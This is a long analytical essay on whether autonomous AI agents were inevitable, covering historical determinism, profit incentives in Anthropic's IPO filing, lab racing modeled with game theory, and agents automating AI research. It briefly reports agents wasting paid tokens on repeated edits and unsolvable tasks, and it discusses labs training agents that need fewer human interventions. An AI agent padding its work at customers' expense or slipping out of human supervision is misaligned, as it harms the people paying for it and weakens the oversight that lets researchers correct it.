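If the yearly chance of making the discovery, p, is 2% to 3%, there is a 54% to 67% chance that it will still be missing after 20 years. If p is 10%, which Clancy thinks possible for important ideas, that chance falls to 12%. The formula treats p as constant, but it may well rise as related knowledge accumulates.

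Clancy and Potter both attribute the large difference between their numbers to important problems attracting many people, who draw on the same materials and methods. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is robust but the positions of the branches and twigs are not. Periods of isolation support this conclusion. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the subjects of their papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

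An AI that carries out tasks for its user clearly belongs to the trunk. Its value was obvious in advance, and Tallinn was already asking in 2011 whether a simple loop would turn a tool into an agent. Anthropic and OpenAI later demonstrated agents that operate a computer within about three months of each other, although the two companies watch each other so closely that these were hardly independent inventions. How long an agent runs before it asks a question, and whether it needs permission to spend money, look much more like branches. Potter's count can't show whether those details were fixed, because it lists inventions that changed history and leaves out designs that people could have built but didn't.

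### Toys with wheels

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, is the most thorough reply to Mechanize. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI models meant to represent individual people. He named Mechanize's position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born.

Drago argues that the essay's Aztec example counts against it. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but had no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that in the second century BC the Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and that nobody made anything as complex until at least the 14th century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

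These examples seriously weaken the claim that societies develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", but they do less to weaken the claim that useful technologies eventually prevail. The Spanish brought carts to Mexico, much as Dafoe's theory would predict. But this happened through conquest, and it doesn't show that the Aztecs would have built carts themselves if left alone.

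Drago expects to be told that he should wait longer, and he objects that nothing could then count against the theory. Its defenders could always say that a missing technology has not arrived yet, or that one people gave up was not decisive. He also notes that the essay's claim narrows from technologies that emerge "almost spontaneously" to only those that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. The objection is fair, because Barnett and colleagues give no way to measure an advantage before the outcome is known. They could fix this by making a prediction in advance, for example that no large economy will go 20 years without unsupervised agents in any line of work where such agents cost half as much as supervised ones. Events could prove that prediction wrong, though a list of past inventions would not be enough to establish it.

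### What restraint has achieved

The essay uses energy as an example of an area where choice is easy because substitutes exist. Drago points out that people deliberately made one of those substitutes competitive. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, but governments subsidized them, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as production grew, and they now compete on price. (Drago says renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but the worldwide share is nearer a third.) He calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up the safer of two technologies relative to the other so that it is ready in time.

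Dafoe thinks this approach is important but hard to carry out. It requires identifying two paths that would both work and then predicting where each would lead. Anyone who could reliably do even the first part could make a fortune in business. He also suspects that historians exaggerate how often an early choice locked in an inferior technology, since some options, such as early electric cars, may just have been less practical. Solar power fits neither side perfectly. Public money supported it for decades when the market would have dropped it, and after that it spread mostly because its cost fell.

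Nuclear weapons are the essay's strongest example of failed restraint. Governments failed to prevent the bomb from existing, but they did a good deal to limit its spread, numbers and use. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more could have built them. South Africa built some and took them apart. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

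Delay can also matter. China kept silk production from spreading westward for centuries, though anyone who learned the secret stood to profit enormously. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the absence of human clones because it has lasted only one generation. But a generation would be a very long time in AI, where less than two years separated Operator from Dots.

A deeper weakness is that the essay treats humanity's poor record of acting together as permanent. The monarchs who failed to control the printing press had no satellites, inspectors or international bodies to work through. Societies' ability to coordinate has changed over time and could improve further, perhaps with help from AI in forecasting and negotiation. Coordinated restraint is therefore possible, though rivals might still fail to agree. The essay's argument holds only if such restraint is impossible, and its only support for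 that is past failures. Dafoe's mechanism has the same weakness, because competition forces a group to adopt a technology only if no agreement holds its competitors back. Dafoe himself says that a globally coordinated humanity could limit its use of AI to what was safe.

### Bicycles, refrigerators and power stations

Historians and sociologists who study how technologies take form offer a separate criticism. Thomas Hughes, Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch edited a landmark 1987 collection that, according to The New Atlantis (2015), urged scholars to see invention as both shaping and shaped by institutions, politics, economics and culture. Pinch and Bijker's best-known example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model for its speed, but many women and older riders thought it dangerous, and the familiar low-wheeled design took about two decades to win.

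Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman's collection *The Social Shaping of Technology*, first published in 1985, includes the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's study of why American kitchens have electric refrigerators that hum, when engineers had also developed silent ones that ran on gas. Cowan found that the gas design worked, but that General Electric and other large companies had far more money to develop and advertise the electric one. Most households would have ended up with a refrigerator either way, but which kind they got depended partly on how much money its makers had.

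Hughes spent much of his career studying electric power. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with him, reports that wary town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for years, and that such episodes convinced him that technology can be tamed. Dafoe draws nearly the opposite lesson from Hughes's work. Britain long kept small local power systems, which suited its tradition of local democracy, until the extra cost became too great and it moved to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War and links it to the pressure of conflict. But in 1926, well before the war, Parliament created the body that built the grid, so ordinary economics seems to have mattered at least as much as war.

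Both readings are reasonable because they concern different periods. The councils decided how their towns got power for a generation, but the cheaper system eventually won. Hughes's idea of momentum connects the two readings. A determinist who looks at a large system late in its life may mistake the results of early decisions for the nature of the technology. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, advised anyone who wanted to direct technological change to master its politics and economics as well as its engineering.

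### Who watches the thousand robots?

By the essay's own rule, people can restrain a technology when an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price. The essay's argument that agents are inevitable therefore depends on the claim that no assistant comes close to fully substituting for an agent, and its only support for that claim is the example of the cleaning robots.

The example leaves out an obvious compromise, in which one person in an office watches a thousand robots and deals with the few rooms where something has gone wrong. This would save nearly all the labor and still leave somebody in charge. Gwern's argument already concerns whether a company would gain by removing that person too, so on this point the claim that the path is fixed adds nothing to the claim that agents perform better.

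Drago answers that people will pay for an alternative. As companies automate jobs, workers will want tools that keep them competitive, and he expects this market to be very large. Individual customers outnumber companies and adopt new products faster, so the makers of these tools could learn and improve more quickly than the makers of tools that replace workers. He warns that the opportunity may not last, since people who have lost their incomes can't buy much.

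Drago's evidence is weaker now because agents have improved a great deal since he wrote. At the time, even optimists spoke of "stumbling agents", and he treated it as agreed that assistants were more useful. His plan also includes agents, in the form of billions of AI models, each loyal to one person, that would complete tasks and trade information on that person's behalf. So he offers an alternative to replacing workers, but not to AI that acts on its own. He and Mechanize disagree largely about whom the agents should work for.

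### Sooner or later, now, and nobody's fault

The word "inevitable" covers three claims that need different evidence: that AI agents would eventually exist, that they had to arrive now and in their present form, and that nobody is responsible for building them.

There is good historical evidence that somebody would have built AI agents eventually. The idea was obvious, the rewards were large and many groups had the means. Potter's count suggests that inventions of this importance seldom depend on one person, and Dafoe's mechanism explains why a society that refused them would come under pressure to accept them. None of this shows that agents must take over every job, the claim Barnett and colleagues set out to prove.

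The evidence on timing is more divided. Dafoe argues that AI breakthroughs have a natural window. The basic method for training neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful, and once they were, any doctoral student could have stumbled on the next step. Drago replies that people repeatedly pushed AI ahead of the market. Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, which is a guess. But the essay's own figure for GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's revenue reflects what customers chose to spend on chips. Decisions about AI partly determined the supply of computing power, so that supply can't independently explain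 AI's timing.

The claim that agents had to take their present form has even less support. The bicycle and the refrigerator suggest that buyers, money and rules settle the details of a technology's form, sometimes differently in different places. Fletcher and Khan (2026) start from the same position in *Pathways to AGI*, treating today's AI products as the outcome of particular business models, interface choices and political priorities. They ask which abandoned projects show that something else was possible.

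History cannot show that nobody is responsible, because that is a moral claim, and even a determinist can reject it. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller agrees with Mechanize that technology largely determines what societies become, but thinks that how they get there matters even when the outcome is fixed. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller argues that people who speed up automation leave everyone else less time to prepare, and should defend that choice openly instead of posing as "innocent agents of gravity".

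Drago says that people who truly believed in inevitability would have no need to recruit, but Barnett and colleagues say only that the destination is fixed and that people can still reach it sooner. On that view, however, they cannot use inevitability to excuse their part in speeding up automation. An engineer who joins Mechanize and brings full automation forward by a month shares responsibility for what happens in that month, good or bad. The company cannot avoid this by saying that she makes no difference to the date, because it would then have no chance to accelerate anything to offer her.

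## The argument that developers and investors chose this direction

If buyers, money and rules determine what form a technology takes, people could have chosen a different kind of AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, thinks this choice is still open. MIT's *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025) summarizes his op-ed, which the Gulf Times published in full. He distinguishes an "AI as adviser," which gives people recommendations suited to their circumstances and lets them decide, from an "autonomous AI," which decides on their behalf. Acemoglu calls both agents, but his adviser is a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

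He prefers AI that advises people, partly because people learn and find purpose by making decisions. He also expects autonomous AI to automate more jobs, which he thinks would end any hope of widely shared prosperity. His most original argument is about bargaining.

Suppose a part costs its supplier $60 to make and is worth $100 to a manufacturer. Any price in between leaves both better off, and two people might settle near $80. If the manufacturer instead uses an agent that will never offer more than $61, and the supplier has no other customer, the supplier's best choice is to accept and keep $1. But if the supplier also uses an agent, one that will never accept less than $99, there is no sale and the $40 of shared gain is lost. Acemoglu compares this to a game of chicken in which two drivers speed toward each other and neither swerves.

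An adviser could recommend the same hard line, but the supplier would know that the person it advises might relent. The manufacturer therefore gains from the agent's autonomy even if the agent is no smarter than the adviser. Gwern's argument doesn't cover this reason to buy agents, because the manufacturer gains at the supplier's expense. Acemoglu gives no example of a company using an agent this way, and a firm that needs the same suppliers next year has reasons to treat them decently.

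### How profit steers research

The op-ed doesn't explain why companies would favor autonomous AI. Acemoglu's academic work on "directed technical change", which goes back to the 1990s, offers an explanation. The theory treats the direction of innovation as an investment decision. In a simplified version, a company that is choosing which product to develop expects a yearly profit of

s × N × v − F

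where N is the number of jobs in which employers would use the product, v is the gain per job for the employer and the seller together, s is the share of that gain the seller keeps, and F is the yearly cost of the research. The gain to society is

N × (v + e) − F

where e is the effect on everyone else, including workers and people harmed by mistakes. The company has no reason to count e, and society doesn't care about s, so the two formulas can favor different products.

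Market size matters because research costs the same however many customers use the result. Acemoglu and the economist Joshua Linn found evidence of this in medicine, where companies introduced more new drugs for age groups whose spending was growing as the US population aged. Markups matter too, because a company can keep more of the gain from a product that customers would find hard to replace, and so may prefer it to a more useful one. Past research also makes the next step in the same direction cheaper, which is one source of the momentum Hughes described.

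Wages can tilt the choice toward automation. A hypothetical claims processor might earn $60,000 but be able to produce only $45,000 of value in her next-best job. The gap could come from seniority, a union or skills that only one employer needs. The figures below are also hypothetical.

| Per year | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output from the worker | $20,000 | $0 |
| Wage the employer saves | $0 | $60,000 |
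| Cost of running the software | $2,000 | $35,000 |
| Gain to employer and seller | $18,000 | $25,000 |
| Loss to the worker | $0 | $15,000 |
| Gain to society | $18,000 | $10,000 |

The employer and the seller do better with the agent, but society does better with the assistant. If the agent's mistakes also cost strangers $5,000 a year, society's gain from it falls to $5,000, while the employer's gain doesn't change. But if the worker could earn $60,000 elsewhere and the agent harmed nobody, the agent would be better for society too. The theory shows how a market can lead to the wrong choice, but only measurements of real products can show that this has happened with AI agents.

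Acemoglu also told MIT Technology Review that companies were marketing agents as replacements for humans, which he called "a losing proposition". This is a different complaint, because the market should eventually correct the mistake if agents disappoint the firms that buy them, but it won't if those firms profit from agents at other people's expense.

### Software budgets and wage budgets

A company that sells an assistant competes for what a customer spends on software. If it sells an agent that can do the work alone, it can also compete for what the customer spends on staff, which is far more. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who put yearly business spending on software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic pointed to more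 than $40 trillion a year in economic value from knowledge workers, about 27 times as much.

Investors have been open about this reasoning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, described an earlier estimate, reported by the Wall Street Journal, that put Anthropic's total addressable market at more than $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly based the estimate on all the work AI could do, instead of on an existing category such as business software. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that for products that replace human work from end to end, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

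A sales target also looks less ambitious when it is compared with a larger market. ION Analytics calculated that $55 billion in revenue would give Anthropic almost 9% of its existing market in 2027, but only 0.7% of the world market for professional services. A 9% share of the existing market would mean beating Microsoft and Google.

Skeptics have good reasons to doubt the larger figures. The investment writer Fred Hickey called the $30 trillion claim absurd, since the US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. Uber once claimed a $6 trillion market by counting travel in all personal cars and public transport. Brunicki himself expected professional investors to treat Anthropic's number as a kind of mission statement, and thought cheaper open-source models could limit the company's share. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, noted that the value of knowledge work differs from the revenue available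 to AI companies.

Competition could also shrink the market as agents take it over. If an agent can do a $60,000 job and several companies sell such agents for $5,000, the market for that job shrinks from $60,000 to $5,000. The wage bill is the most a seller can charge, and a seller can charge close to that only if it has few rivals. The investors' case therefore depends on the markup, s, as well as the size of the market.

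### A thousand times the tokens

Agents also bring in more revenue because they use more tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times more tokens than a conversation about code and about 3,500 times more than a single-answer coding question. The paper's abstract gives a round figure of 1,000 times more.

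Most of these are tokens that the agent reads, because its software feeds the whole history of the job back into the model at every step. If each step adds k tokens, then over n steps the model processes

k × (1 + 2 + ... + n) = k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the total is 2.55 million, or 1,275 times as many as a single exchange of 2,000. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

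The difference in price is smaller, because sellers usually discount text the model has already processed. At a hypothetical $3 per million tokens, the single exchange would cost 0.6 cents and the 50-step job would cost $7.65 without the discount. If repeated text were billed at a tenth of the normal price, the job would cost about $1.04, still more than 170 times as much as the exchange.

These figures apply to one kind of work, and they compare different jobs, since answering a question about a bug isn't the same as fixing it. Still, they show how much a company that charges by the token can gain when a customer switches from asking for advice to delegating work.

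Some of this spending does customers little good. Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive attempts, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Agents also kept working on problems they couldn't solve, and customers who pay by the token are charged for those failures. On average, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.

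This may give sellers a reason to tolerate waste, but there is evidence that they also try to reduce it. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's claim that the model cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. Customers can also reduce costs themselves. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that more careful instructions could substantially reduce token use on some coding tasks. A seller with competitors can't profit from waste for long, but it can still profit from the much larger difference in token use between a chat and a delegated job.

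### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. In early 2025 the company earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, including training new models. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 per dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million.

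Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's prospectus, gives $13.06 billion in usage-based revenue for the first half of 2026 and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. Usage-based revenue isn't all from agents, since a company that runs an ordinary chatbot on Anthropic's models also pays by the token. But how customers pay affects what Anthropic wants them to do. A subscriber who runs an agent all night for a fixed fee costs the company money, while a business that pays by the token brings in more revenue by doing the same.

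The analysis also compares what people spend on the business plan, Claude Enterprise. In the third quarter of 2026, users who didn't use the coding agent, Claude Code, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. This sets one group's average against another group's heaviest spenders, so it doesn't measure the gap between typical users, but it does show how much revenue one person using an agent can bring in. At these rates, the average user without Claude Code brings in less than $900 a year and a heavy Claude Code user up to about $18,000, which looks more like part of a salary than the price of a software license.

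Anthropic counts the cost of computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense, treating free chat as a way to find customers. Its main measure of how much existing customers increase their spending excludes individual subscribers, because they pay a fixed price.

In September 2026, according to the passages Rijo quotes, the company also "began merging Claude Cowork and Claude.ai", its agent for office work and its chat product. Users can now go from a simple question to a complex task in the same conversation. This may be convenient for them, and it also exposes everyone who came to ask a question to the product that earns more.

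When Anthropic filed, OpenAI was still private and had not released a comparable breakdown of what its chat and agent customers spend. Its decision to launch Dots on the expensive Pro plan fits the same pattern, although scarce computing power was part of the reason.

### How much say investors have

Public shareholders' votes will have little effect on whether Anthropic builds agents. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public investors won't be able to outvote them on those matters. A separate trust will choose most of the board. Anthropic also had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it didn't urgently need anyone's approval to try a different product.

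Anthropic's contracts limit it more. Fried reports $637 billion in commitments to pay for computing, more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Lorica estimates nearly $800 billion, based on individual deals. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice, but many of the deals require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their spending at any time.

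Anthropic would need far fewer customers to sustain its revenue if they used agents heavily. To keep earning about $67 billion a year, its pace in the third quarter, it would need about 75 million office workers on its business plan at $900 each, or fewer than 4 million heavy users of agents at $18,000 each. The company could still choose to sell advisers, but it would struggle to cover its costs with them.

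This is an early stage of Hughes's momentum. The contracts help explain why it would now be expensive to change course, but not why Anthropic's founders chose agents in the first place, since they presumably signed the contracts because they already expected demand for agents. Lorica adds that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, so a pause in development would quickly hurt sales.

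### Karpf's digital butlers

Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, argued in 2024 that developers had previously failed to deliver agents because nobody could make enough money from them. In 1990 the BBC broadcast *Hyperland*, in which the novelist Douglas Adams imagined a software agent dressed as a butler. In the early 1990s Nicholas Negroponte and others at the MIT Media Lab insisted that such agents would soon arrive. Engineers worked on agents and started companies, which investors funded.

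Instead, people got Facebook's feed, which keeps them on Facebook, and Amazon's recommendations, which sell them more products. Karpf called these "digital sales associates" and concluded that "the trajectory of any new technology bends toward money". He doubted that the new wave of agents would be any different. Companies were talking about spending $5 billion or $10 billion to train a model, and he couldn't see who would pay for an agent that planned children's birthday parties. He expected agents to become a luxury, unless companies paid for them by selling users' personal data.

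Karpf understates the technical problem when he says that companies could have built software agents 10, 20 or 30 years earlier. The software of 1994 couldn't understand a request like "plan a party for a boy who loves dragons", let alone deal with a bakery's reply. General Magic, an Apple spinoff, went public in 1995 on the promise of agents that would run errands across computer networks. It found few customers at a time when few people were online and its agents could do very little. Lack of profit and lack of capability are hard to separate in cases like this, because a product that barely works rarely makes money.

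Karpf offered his prediction as a hard test of his theory, and the results are mixed. Agents did reach the public, including on OpenAI's cheaper plan. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic's prospectus contains no plan to sell advertising, so one major company is funding its agents without the business model Karpf feared. His theory did better than his prediction, because the money turned out to be in selling coding agents to businesses that employ programmers. The butlers came later and are a smaller part of Anthropic's business, since individual subscriptions bring in less than a fifth of its revenue.

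### Selling the future and sharing the blame

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable helps companies raise money. AGI is a loosely defined level of AI that would match people across most kinds of work, and the argument applies to agents only by extension. In the institute's view, if AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for data centers, and governments have an excuse to leave the companies alone. The claim that a rival will build it anyway also makes objections seem pointless.

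To show how commercial the idea of AGI can be, the institute cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to produce $100 billion in profits. It also cites the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money in the 1980s on promises of general progress in AI and failed to meet its own goals.

However, a sales pitch can be true, and the institute's case depended partly on the companies having little to show for their promises. Anthropic now has billions in revenue from agents and other products that customers use every day. Part of the argument still holds, because confident predictions can help bring about what they predict. Investors who expect agents to replace a large share of office work fund the computing that agents need, and that money can't go to other designs. This can happen whether or not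 the people making the predictions believe them.

The word "agent" may also be commercially useful. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people grant one another, along with responsibility, and not a quantity inside a machine. If a company persuades the public that its model acts with growing agency, people may blame the model for the harm it does instead of the company that built and sold it.

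In 2024, Air Canada tried to avoid liability for a mistake by its website chatbot by suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounted fares. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument and made it pay. The case doesn't settle who would pay for an agent's mistakes, because the chatbot only gave information and Air Canada was using it to serve its own customers.

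Timaite and Castelle identify an incentive but don't show that it led any company to build agents. If companies did manage to shift blame this way, Acemoglu's theory implies that they would ignore harm they don't have to pay for, so agents would look more profitable than they are for society.

### Buyers who can leave

Sellers can't keep earning money from products that buyers refuse. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and nearly 2,000 of them pay it at least $1 million a year. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have cut back on Claude Code because of the cost. Enough others have spent more to make up for those cuts, which suggests that they find it valuable, though it doesn't show that they benefit as much as they expect.

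This reply is less conclusive because revenue from coding agents is weak evidence that the rest of the economy wants autonomy. Half of the 500 largest US companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter those payments made up less than 0.1% of their total expenses. Companies may not scrutinize such a small cost closely. Lorica also warns that programmers may be unusual customers. When software gets cheaper, companies often want more of it, but an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims.

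The other main reply is that companies with very different owners ended up with the same kind of product. Anthropic's founders control most votes, Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit, yet all three sell agents. If investors' preferences had set the direction, one might expect the companies' products to differ more.

These companies are less independent than they look, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and resell its models while competing with it. More importantly, Acemoglu's theory predicts the same convergence, because companies that face the same wages and liability laws should tend to choose the same products, whoever owns them. Researchers with nothing to sell are a better comparison. A group at Princeton University created SWE-bench, the original version of the test that Bai and colleagues used,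 and then released an agent, free of charge, that could take it. They might have been following the industry's interests, but they did not stand to gain the money that employers spend on wages. Some of the appeal of agents evidently comes from the technical problem itself.

### What profit explains and performance doesn't

If performance drives the shift to agents, they should spread wherever they do better work. If profit also drives it, they should spread fastest where they replace expensive labor and where somebody else pays for mistakes. Programming fits both explanations, because programmers earn high salaries and agents can test their own code. A field with high wages but no quick way to check results would be a better test. If companies push autonomous agents there before those agents perform as well as supervised ones, profit is the better explanation.

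The profit argument also explains some commercial choices that the performance argument does not. Treating free chat as an advertisement for an agent doesn't make the agent work better, and neither does earning more when a customer delegates a task than when the same customer asks for advice. If delegation and advice would serve a customer equally well, only the profit argument, of the two, gives a reason to expect the seller to promote delegation.

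Changing how companies charge could help separate these motives. A seller that charged a fixed price for each finished repair would gain by using fewer tokens, so it would have no reason to prefer long jobs. It would still want to replace the programmer's hours, because the employer would pay at most what it saved on wages. If autonomy kept increasing under that pricing, token sales couldn't be the reason, and wage budgets or better performance would have to explain the increase.

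## The argument that competition between laboratories forces it

People who blame competition think that some laboratory leaders would prefer to go slower but can't do so alone without letting a rival take the lead. The profit argument, by contrast, assumes that laboratories build agents because they want to.

Some leaders do ask for a slower pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. Three months earlier, Anthropic had said it would support a pause if several leading laboratories in more than one country stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

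### Two laboratories, two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two simple models of this situation. In both, laboratories A and B each choose whether to wait or rush. A laboratory that waits keeps people checking its agents' work and holds back its next AI model until it is satisfied that the last one is safe. A laboratory that rushes does neither. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

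| What they do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A rushes, B waits | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A waits, B rushes | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Both rush | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The games differ only in what a laboratory gets by rushing while its rival waits. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 5, which is more than the 3 it would get if it also waited. If the rival rushes, the laboratory still does better by rushing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Both laboratories therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

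A promise to wait won't hold in this game without a penalty, because each laboratory gains by breaking it whatever the other does. If a regulator or a contract takes more than 2 points from any laboratory that rushes, waiting becomes the better choice in every case. Playing repeated rounds can also deter rushing, without a regulator. If B responds to a broken promise by rushing in every later round, A gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each round after that, so A should keep its promise if it expects more than one further round. The threat won't deter A if winning the current round would give it a lead that nobody could close.

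In the assurance game, rushing alone pays only 2, perhaps because the leaders believe that a hurried AI would endanger them as well. Each laboratory does best by matching the other. Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that B will wait. A's average payoff is 3q if it waits and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, if it rushes. Waiting is better when

3q > 1 + q

which means when q is above one half. No penalty is necessary, but each laboratory needs good evidence of what the other is doing, for example from inspectors.

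The necessary level of trust can be high. If the payoff for being left behind were −2 instead of 0, q would have to exceed three quarters. Adding rivals also makes it less likely that all of them will wait. If A has five rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all five wait is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That would be enough in the original game, but not in the version with the −2 payoff.

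Real laboratories may not share the same payoffs. If B is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will rush, and A will then rush too, even if A would have waited for a partner it could trust. An outsider would see only that both were rushing. Anthropic's condition for a pause is what a laboratory in an assurance game would ask for, but a laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer, since it would give up nothing until its rivals accepted.

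### Agents that build the next model

Competition alone doesn't explain why laboratories build agents, since they could race to build the best adviser instead. The race favors autonomy because an agent that can do AI research can help its owner build the next model. In the extreme case, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement.

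Faster research would make any lead more valuable. If each new generation of models takes 12 months to build, a laboratory three months ahead of its rival leads by a quarter of a generation. If agents cut the building time to three months for both laboratories, the same lead would be a full generation. A three-month delay, which used to be an inconvenience, would then leave a laboratory selling last generation's model.

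In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the September goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified research jobs, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. OpenAI wants the 2028 researcher to work under human supervision too, and admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

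In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic described a progression from people writing code on laptops, through chatbots that supplied snippets, to agents that now delegate hours of work to other agents. It labeled the next and last stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, "Closing the loop" and dated it "20XX?". It said recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable".

### How much of the research agents do

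By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, including time spent on work that led nowhere, though Kahn describes it as three days of research output.

The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000, roughly another salary. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day.

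People still made most of the larger decisions, and high-level planning took up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI released further results in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

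According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, as the doubling of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied showed. Anthropic also runs tests that are closer to research. In one, a model has to make training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about 3-fold on average in May 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. An experienced researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

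Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a human had taken a poor detour, and asked models what to do next. Mythos Preview suggested the better step in 64% of cases, up from 51% for a model released six months earlier. But the sample includes only cases where the person went wrong, so it can't show how often the model would have gone wrong where the person was right. A laboratory would need to know both rates before letting the model choose the direction of research.

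### Demand from inside the laboratory

Research stalls each time an agent stops for a researcher's help. A laboratory in a hurry therefore has a reason to train agents that need fewer interventions, even if no customer has asked for agents. It can also judge the results itself by checking whether its experiments ran and its models improved.

Agents could be worth building to speed up AI development even if they disappoint ordinary businesses. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He still expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert, by 2030, because he expects AI to speed up its own development.

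Customers still matter because their payments help fund the computing, but they may get autonomy they didn't ask for. OpenAI sells Codex and its own researchers use it, so training that helps Codex run longer experiments without supervision can also change how it behaves for customers.

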